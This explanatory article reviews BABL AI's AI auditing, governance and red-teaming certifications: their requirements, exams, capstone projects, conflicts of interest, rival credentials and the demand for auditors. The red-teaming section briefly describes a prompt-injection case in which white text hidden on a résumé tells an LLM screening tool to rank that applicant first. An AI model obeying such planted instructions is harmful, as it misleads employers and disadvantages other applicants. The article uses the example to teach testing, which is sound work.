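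BABL AI sells a $99 AI literacy course meant to help employers meet this duty, though the Act doesn't require a certificate. The weaker wording makes it easier for a short course to count as a suitable measure, but it also gives employers less reason to buy one, since they can choose other measures.

A general course is also unlikely to be enough. Employers must consider what their staff already know, how they will use the system and whom it will affect. Recruiters who use the résumé tool should learn what its score means and what happens to good applicants ranked below 50 when recruiters stop reading there, which no off-the-shelf course will teach them.

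BABL AI's co-founder Jeffery Recker also teaches a beginner's course on the Act itself. It has a little over an hour of lectures, including five minutes on AI literacy, and covers risk categories, duties for high-risk systems and fines. According to BABL AI's *Introduction to The EU AI Act*, the course normally costs $99 but is free for a limited time. While it is free, it is a sensible first step for anyone considering the QMS certification.

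### Governance for business and legal professionals

BABL AI's *AI Governance for Business Professionals Certificate Program* is a shorter certification for managers who need to oversee AI but not audit it. It has one course each on AI fundamentals, risk and governance, and requires no technical background. BABL AI estimates that each course takes up to a week.

Students learn to recognize AI risks and recommend suitable controls, using the EU AI Act, ISO 42001 and the NIST framework. This should suit a human resources director who has to decide whether to buy the résumé tool and what to ask the vendor, but it wouldn't prepare them to check the vendor's bias test. The version for legal professionals adds a fourth course.

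### The testing bootcamp

The AI Test, Evaluation and Red Teaming Specialist Bootcamp is for people who want to test AI systems themselves, whereas the courses described so far teach people to manage AI or judge other people's work on it. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. *AI Test, Evaluation, and Red Teaming* (Werner, 2026) reports that Brown created the bootcamp because many professionals he met during BABL AI's audits understood governance but had little practice in designing tests, running them and interpreting the results.

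Evaluating a system is different from auditing it. Suppose the résumé tool's vendor says that changing an applicant's name doesn't affect the ranking. An evaluator would change only the names on several hundred résumés, run the tool on both versions and count how often the ranking changed. The vendor's own engineers could make this measurement.

An auditor would check whether that test used realistic résumés and the current version of the tool, and whether staff left out bad results. If the auditor reruns the test, evaluation becomes part of the audit, but testing alone doesn't require the tester to be independent or to issue an opinion.

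Red teaming looks for weaknesses in the tool that applicants could exploit. If the tool uses a language model, a red teamer might hide an instruction in white text on a résumé, telling the model to rank that applicant first. One success proves that the weakness exists, but doesn't show how often applicants will exploit it.

Tests that find no problems prove less than people tend to think. If a tool fails 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 random tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An evaluator who finds none can be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. For a tool that processes 100,000 résumés a year, that could still mean almost 1,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble normal use, so it doesn't cover applicants who try to trick the tool.

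The bootcamp covers this kind of statistical reasoning, along with risk assessment, red teaming and monitoring after release. Werner announced live workshops starting on 23 March 2026, at $3,000 per place. Applicants needed to know some Python and statistics, have some background in AI assurance and pass an entrance exam. The bootcamp is therefore a plausible next step after the auditor program for students who can code, but most of its non-technical students would need to learn Python first.

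BABL AI treated the first group as early adopters who would help it develop a full certification, which it expected to launch later in 2026. Participants were to receive a completion certificate and priority access to the eventual exam. The bootcamp was scheduled to end in late April. BABL AI doesn't appear to have announced the certification since then, or published anything about how the first group did. Until it announces the certification, a future student would be paying for the training and a completion certificate, with no fixed date for the exam.

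## What the certification requires and what it shows

A person who lists BABL AI's auditor training on a résumé may have passed an exam and a practical project, or may only have watched lectures and taken quizzes. In its October 2024 handbook, BABL AI distinguishes three credentials with similar names:

| Credential | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Certificate of completion | All lectures in one course, with at least 70% on the quizzes |
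| Professional Certificate in AI & Algorithm Auditing | All five core courses |
| Certified AI & Algorithm Auditor | Professional certificate, capstone, exam, code of ethics, yearly renewal |

The professional certificate requires no work beyond the five courses. But BABL AI suggests that holders use the title "AI & Algorithm Audit Specialist", which an employer could easily mistake for the title of a certified auditor.

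### Exam, code and renewal

To be certified, a student must score at least 70% on the capstone and pass an exam of about 40 questions, which BABL AI supervises over Zoom. The questions are about case studies and are either multiple choice or short answer. Most are non-technical, and BABL AI supplies any equations. Its list of requirements doesn't include a pass mark for the exam.

The sample questions vary in difficulty. One asks why an auditor needs sufficient and appropriate evidence, and one of the wrong choices is that it makes the work more time-consuming. A much better question asks the student to design a test for discrimination in the résumé tool, specifying the data and a numerical measure. A good answer would be to swap the names on résumés and compare selection rates. Eight of the ten sample questions are multiple-choice, so the real exam may test recognition more than judgment.

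Certified auditors must follow the code of ethics of the standards non-profit ForHumanity. BABL AI planned to replace it with a code from the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, which was still writing one in 2024. Auditors renew the certification each year through a short refresher exam, continuing education or both.

In July 2026, BABL AI's main program page still listed the five courses, the capstone, the exam and a code of conduct as requirements, but it didn't mention renewal. Eligibility has changed more. In the handbook, BABL AI reserved the exam mainly for its own auditors, as it did with the quality management exam, but it now sells the certification as a standard package.

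In January 2026, BABL AI's store also listed an exit interview as a requirement, but neither the handbook nor the later page mentions one. Students should ask whether the interview and annual renewal are still required. Employers should ask when a certified applicant last renewed.

### The capstone project

The capstone gives an employer better evidence of skill than the quizzes do. *An Interview with Mert Çuhadaroğlu* (Werner, 2025) describes the capstone projects that BABL AI's training manager evaluates. In the months before the interview, most were about large language models in hiring, education, healthcare or pharmaceuticals. Students write a CIDA narrative, assess the risks, design governance controls, and carry out a plan for testing bias and accuracy.

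That last part goes further than the core courses, which mainly teach students to judge other people's tests. Çuhadaroğlu's students can set up a system themselves by writing standing instructions for a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini and then test how it performs under different conditions.

For example, a student could tell a chatbot to score résumés from 1 to 10 against a job description. They would submit each résumé once under a man's name and once under a woman's, then compare the scores. But chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. If an unchanged résumé scores 7 on one run and 8 on the next, a one-point gap between the two names in a single run is weak evidence of bias. The student would have to repeat each test several times to separate bias from random variation.

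A project like this is easier than an audit partly because the student built the system, so nobody is hiding bad results or failing to hand over documents. BABL AI says the capstone covers audit practices, but Werner doesn't mention students judging a client's evidence or writing an assurance opinion.

An outsider also can't easily tell what a score of 70% means, because BABL AI doesn't explain the marking scheme in the handbook. Çuhadaroğlu evaluates most of the projects, which should keep the marking fairly consistent, but an employer would learn more by asking to read the project.

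### Working without an experienced auditor

BABL AI's advertising makes the certification sound much more advanced than its handbook does. In its store, the company calls the certification "globally recognized for its rigor" and says "Big Four" firms, government agencies and certification bodies trust it. The company's digital badge page, *Certified AI & Algorithm Auditor*, labels the certification "Advanced" and describes graduates as "prepared to lead in AI audit and assurance".

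The handbook, by contrast, says the program prepares graduates only for supervised junior work, and that the supervisor should work at a firm with a mature quality management system. The 2026 page keeps the warning about supervision but drops the part about the firm. The firm matters too, because a good audit firm checks for conflicts of interest before accepting a client and often has a second person review difficult work.

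The handbook is more believable because BABL AI has no commercial reason to understate what its training achieves. The company doesn't name the Big Four firms that supposedly trust the certification, and the claim could mean only that some of their employees took a course. The claim about certification bodies has slightly more support, since TÜV Rheinland resells the program.

Suppose the résumé tool's vendor asks a graduate who works alone to audit its claim that the disparate impact ratio for women is at least 0.8. She can recalculate the ratio from the vendor's spreadsheet. But if someone deleted 50 unfavorable results before sending it, her figure will match the vendor's even if the claim is false.

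Experience doesn't eliminate this problem. *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*, BABL AI's case study for the UK government, acknowledges that clients can lie, hide problems or alter test results in ways the company can't detect. But an experienced auditor has a better idea of which records to request and which explanations to doubt. The certification requires only one capstone, whereas all of BABL AI's auditors have done risk and bias assessments for other clients, according to the same case study.

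The graduate should therefore decline the audit unless someone with assurance experience will supervise it and take responsibility for the opinion. Asking Brown questions in the weekly sessions wouldn't replace that supervision, because Brown wouldn't have examined the vendor's evidence. The graduate could still do an assessment for the vendor, help it prepare for another firm's audit, or manage AI risks for an employer. She would have to make clear that none of this work is independent assurance.

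The limit matters less for someone with years of experience in financial or IT auditing. That person knows how to plan an audit and question evidence, and mainly needs help with the technical parts. In the December 2025 interview, Brown and Çuhadaroğlu say supervision remains critical for people new to auditing.

### Jobs and graduates

A newcomer who needs supervision has to find an organization that does this work. BABL AI is one, and at least three of its students have gone on to work there:

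- Luna Olavarria Gallegos was one of the first two graduates in October 2023. About five weeks later, BABL AI announced that it had recruited her as an auditor.
- Goldah Nekesa Matete, a human rights lawyer and certified auditor, joined as a consultant, according to BABL AI's *Company News*.
- Emily Brown came from marketing and operations, took the introductory course and offered to help. By November 2025 she was interim chief of staff and was finishing her certification, as Werner (2025), in *Breaking Into AI Governance*, reports.

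These cases show that the training can lead to work at BABL AI, but not how often. Only the first is clearly a job as an auditor.

In the interview with Çuhadaroğlu, BABL AI says demand for "AI auditor" as a separate job title is still emerging. Brown says many organizations are adding AI duties to existing jobs in internal audit, compliance, privacy, quality management and model risk management, which means checking the models that banks and other firms rely on. He gives no figures, but his account fits the graduates BABL AI quotes, several of whom work in governance or risk at large organizations.

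If Brown is right, the certification is worth more to a bank's compliance officer than to someone leaving an unrelated career. The compliance officer already has an employer, colleagues who understand controls and probably some AI systems to examine. The career changer has to find all of these, with a credential that many hiring managers may not recognize.

There are no good figures for checking any of this. BABL AI doesn't appear to publish how many people it has certified, what share of students pass or how many now do audits. In January 2026, it updated Werner's announcement of the first graduates to say that enrollment had continued to grow, but gave no number. The hundreds of people whose feedback Werner mentioned in 2024 weren't necessarily graduates.

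Independent reviews are also hard to find, so most of the available feedback is testimonials. The main program page has eight, all positive. Graduates praise the teaching and say they feel more confident, but none says that the certification led to a job or that an employer asked for it.

The store page has three testimonials. One is from Luna, who praised the program before BABL AI announced her recruitment. Another is from "Mert", an auditor and educator in the first cohort, who is probably Çuhadaroğlu, although BABL AI gives only a first name. If so, two of the three people quoted have worked for the company, which the page doesn't mention. Their praise may be sincere, but it is weaker evidence than praise from someone with no such connection.

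### One firm as teacher, examiner and employer

BABL AI teaches the courses, sets the exam, marks the capstone and sometimes hires the graduates. It has a financial reason to pass students, since failures could put off future customers. It may still mark strictly, but no outside body appears to check its marking.

The best reply is that an auditing firm knows what the work requires. A university or training company might teach bias testing without having asked a vendor for its records. BABL AI also has good reason to be strict with people it wants to hire, because a bad auditor could harm its clients and reputation.

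That is a strong argument for letting BABL AI design the training, but a weaker one for letting it decide who passes. The company bears the consequences of certifying a bad auditor only if it hires that person. If the graduate works elsewhere, BABL AI keeps the fee and the other employer bears most of the consequences.

ForHumanity separates these roles more clearly. Its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) requires the organization that writes the criteria and certifies individuals to be a non-profit independent of audit firms. Audit firms then employ the certified people. ForHumanity still teaches and examines the same students and charges for certification, so it also has some incentive to pass them. Its separation from the audit firms isn't complete either, because BABL AI lists Brown as a member of ForHumanity's board.

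BABL AI could keep teaching and still answer much of the objection by publishing pass rates and a marking scheme, and by having an outside auditor mark a sample of the capstones without knowing the students' names. Until it does something like this, the certification shows that BABL AI thinks someone is ready for junior work. That is useful to employers that trust BABL AI's judgment, but much less so to those that have never heard of the company.

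### Rival credentials

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, takes almost the opposite approach with its Advanced in AI Audit credential, which is open only to people who already hold its Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA) qualification or another listed audit or accounting credential, such as a US CPA. Accountants and internal auditors also need a role focused on IT audit or advice. According to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, the exam has 90 questions, a third on AI governance and risk. O*NET OnLine's *Certification*, an entry on a US government careers site, lists renewal every three years through continuing education.

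ForHumanity certifies auditors for particular sets of criteria. It offers courses on the EU AI Act, the Digital Services Act and New York's hiring law, among others, and requires students to take a foundations course first. Students need at least 70% on every quiz before they can take a supervised, closed-book exam. When the courses launched in 2022, ForHumanity promised to keep the foundations course free and charge for certification exams.

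IEEE, the engineers' association, offers a broader credential in AI ethics called CertifAIEd. IEEE requires a year of work experience with AI and publishes a register of holders, so employers can easily check whether someone holds the credential.

| Credential | Entry requirement | Assessment | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BABL AI certified auditor | No audit experience | Capstone and exam of about 40 questions | Yearly, in the 2024 handbook |
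| ISACA Advanced in AI Audit | CISA or another listed qualification | 90-question exam | Every three years |
| ForHumanity Certified Auditor | Foundations course and quizzes | Closed-book exam for each set of criteria | Continuing education |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | One year of work with AI | Exam | Every three years |

BABL AI's advantage is the capstone, since the other three organizations don't list a comparable project among their requirements. Werner reports that graduates with credentials from larger organizations often say they learned to do the work at BABL AI. This is the company's own account, but plausible, because someone can pass an exam without having tested a system.

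For someone who already qualifies, ISACA's credential is probably the better one to show an audit employer, because its holders qualified in auditing or accounting before they started on AI. A lawyer or policy specialist without such a qualification has to choose among the other three. ForHumanity's suits someone who wants to check systems against ForHumanity's own criteria, and BABL AI's suits someone who wants practice in the whole audit process.

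None of the four organizations lists a period of supervised AI auditing among its requirements. ForHumanity suggested in its 2023 manual that it might add an apprenticeship as the field develops. An apprenticeship would fill the gap BABL AI warns about better than a longer exam would.

### Does anyone require a particular qualification?

New York City's Local Law 144 creates demand for auditors by requiring yearly bias audits, but the rules the city adopted in 2023 don't require auditors to hold a certificate or license. They define an independent auditor by impartiality. The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the software, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a direct financial interest in either.

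The graduate working alone could therefore be legally free to do the audit that BABL AI's handbook suggests she isn't ready for. Only her own judgment and the client's caution would then prevent a bad audit.

BABL AI tells clients in its UK government case study that its auditors hold ForHumanity's certification for New York hiring audits. It doesn't mention its own certification there, although the case study may predate it. ForHumanity's credential is therefore worth considering for anyone who wants to specialize in these audits, though the city doesn't require it.

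ISO/IEC 42006 is relevant to a different job, auditing for the organizations that certify companies against ISO 42001, the management standard covered in BABL AI's governance course. It sets requirements for those organizations. Standards of this type normally require a certification body to show that its auditors are competent, and it can use training, exams and experience as evidence. BABL AI recommends its program to these auditors but doesn't explain which requirements the program meets. A student who wants this work should ask a certification body what it accepts before enrolling.

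The newest demand comes from the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six AI companies signed in September 2026. In December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

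The commitments quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, don't include any qualification for the auditor. A month earlier, Desai (2026) had asked in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though she runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements.

The accord is unlikely to create many openings for BABL AI's graduates soon. Only six companies signed it, and the controls they promised include making sure that models don't access computer systems in unexpected ways. Auditing such controls requires knowledge of AI agents, which the auditor program seems to barely cover. A graduate might join one of these audits as a junior member of a team, but would need more technical training to test the models.
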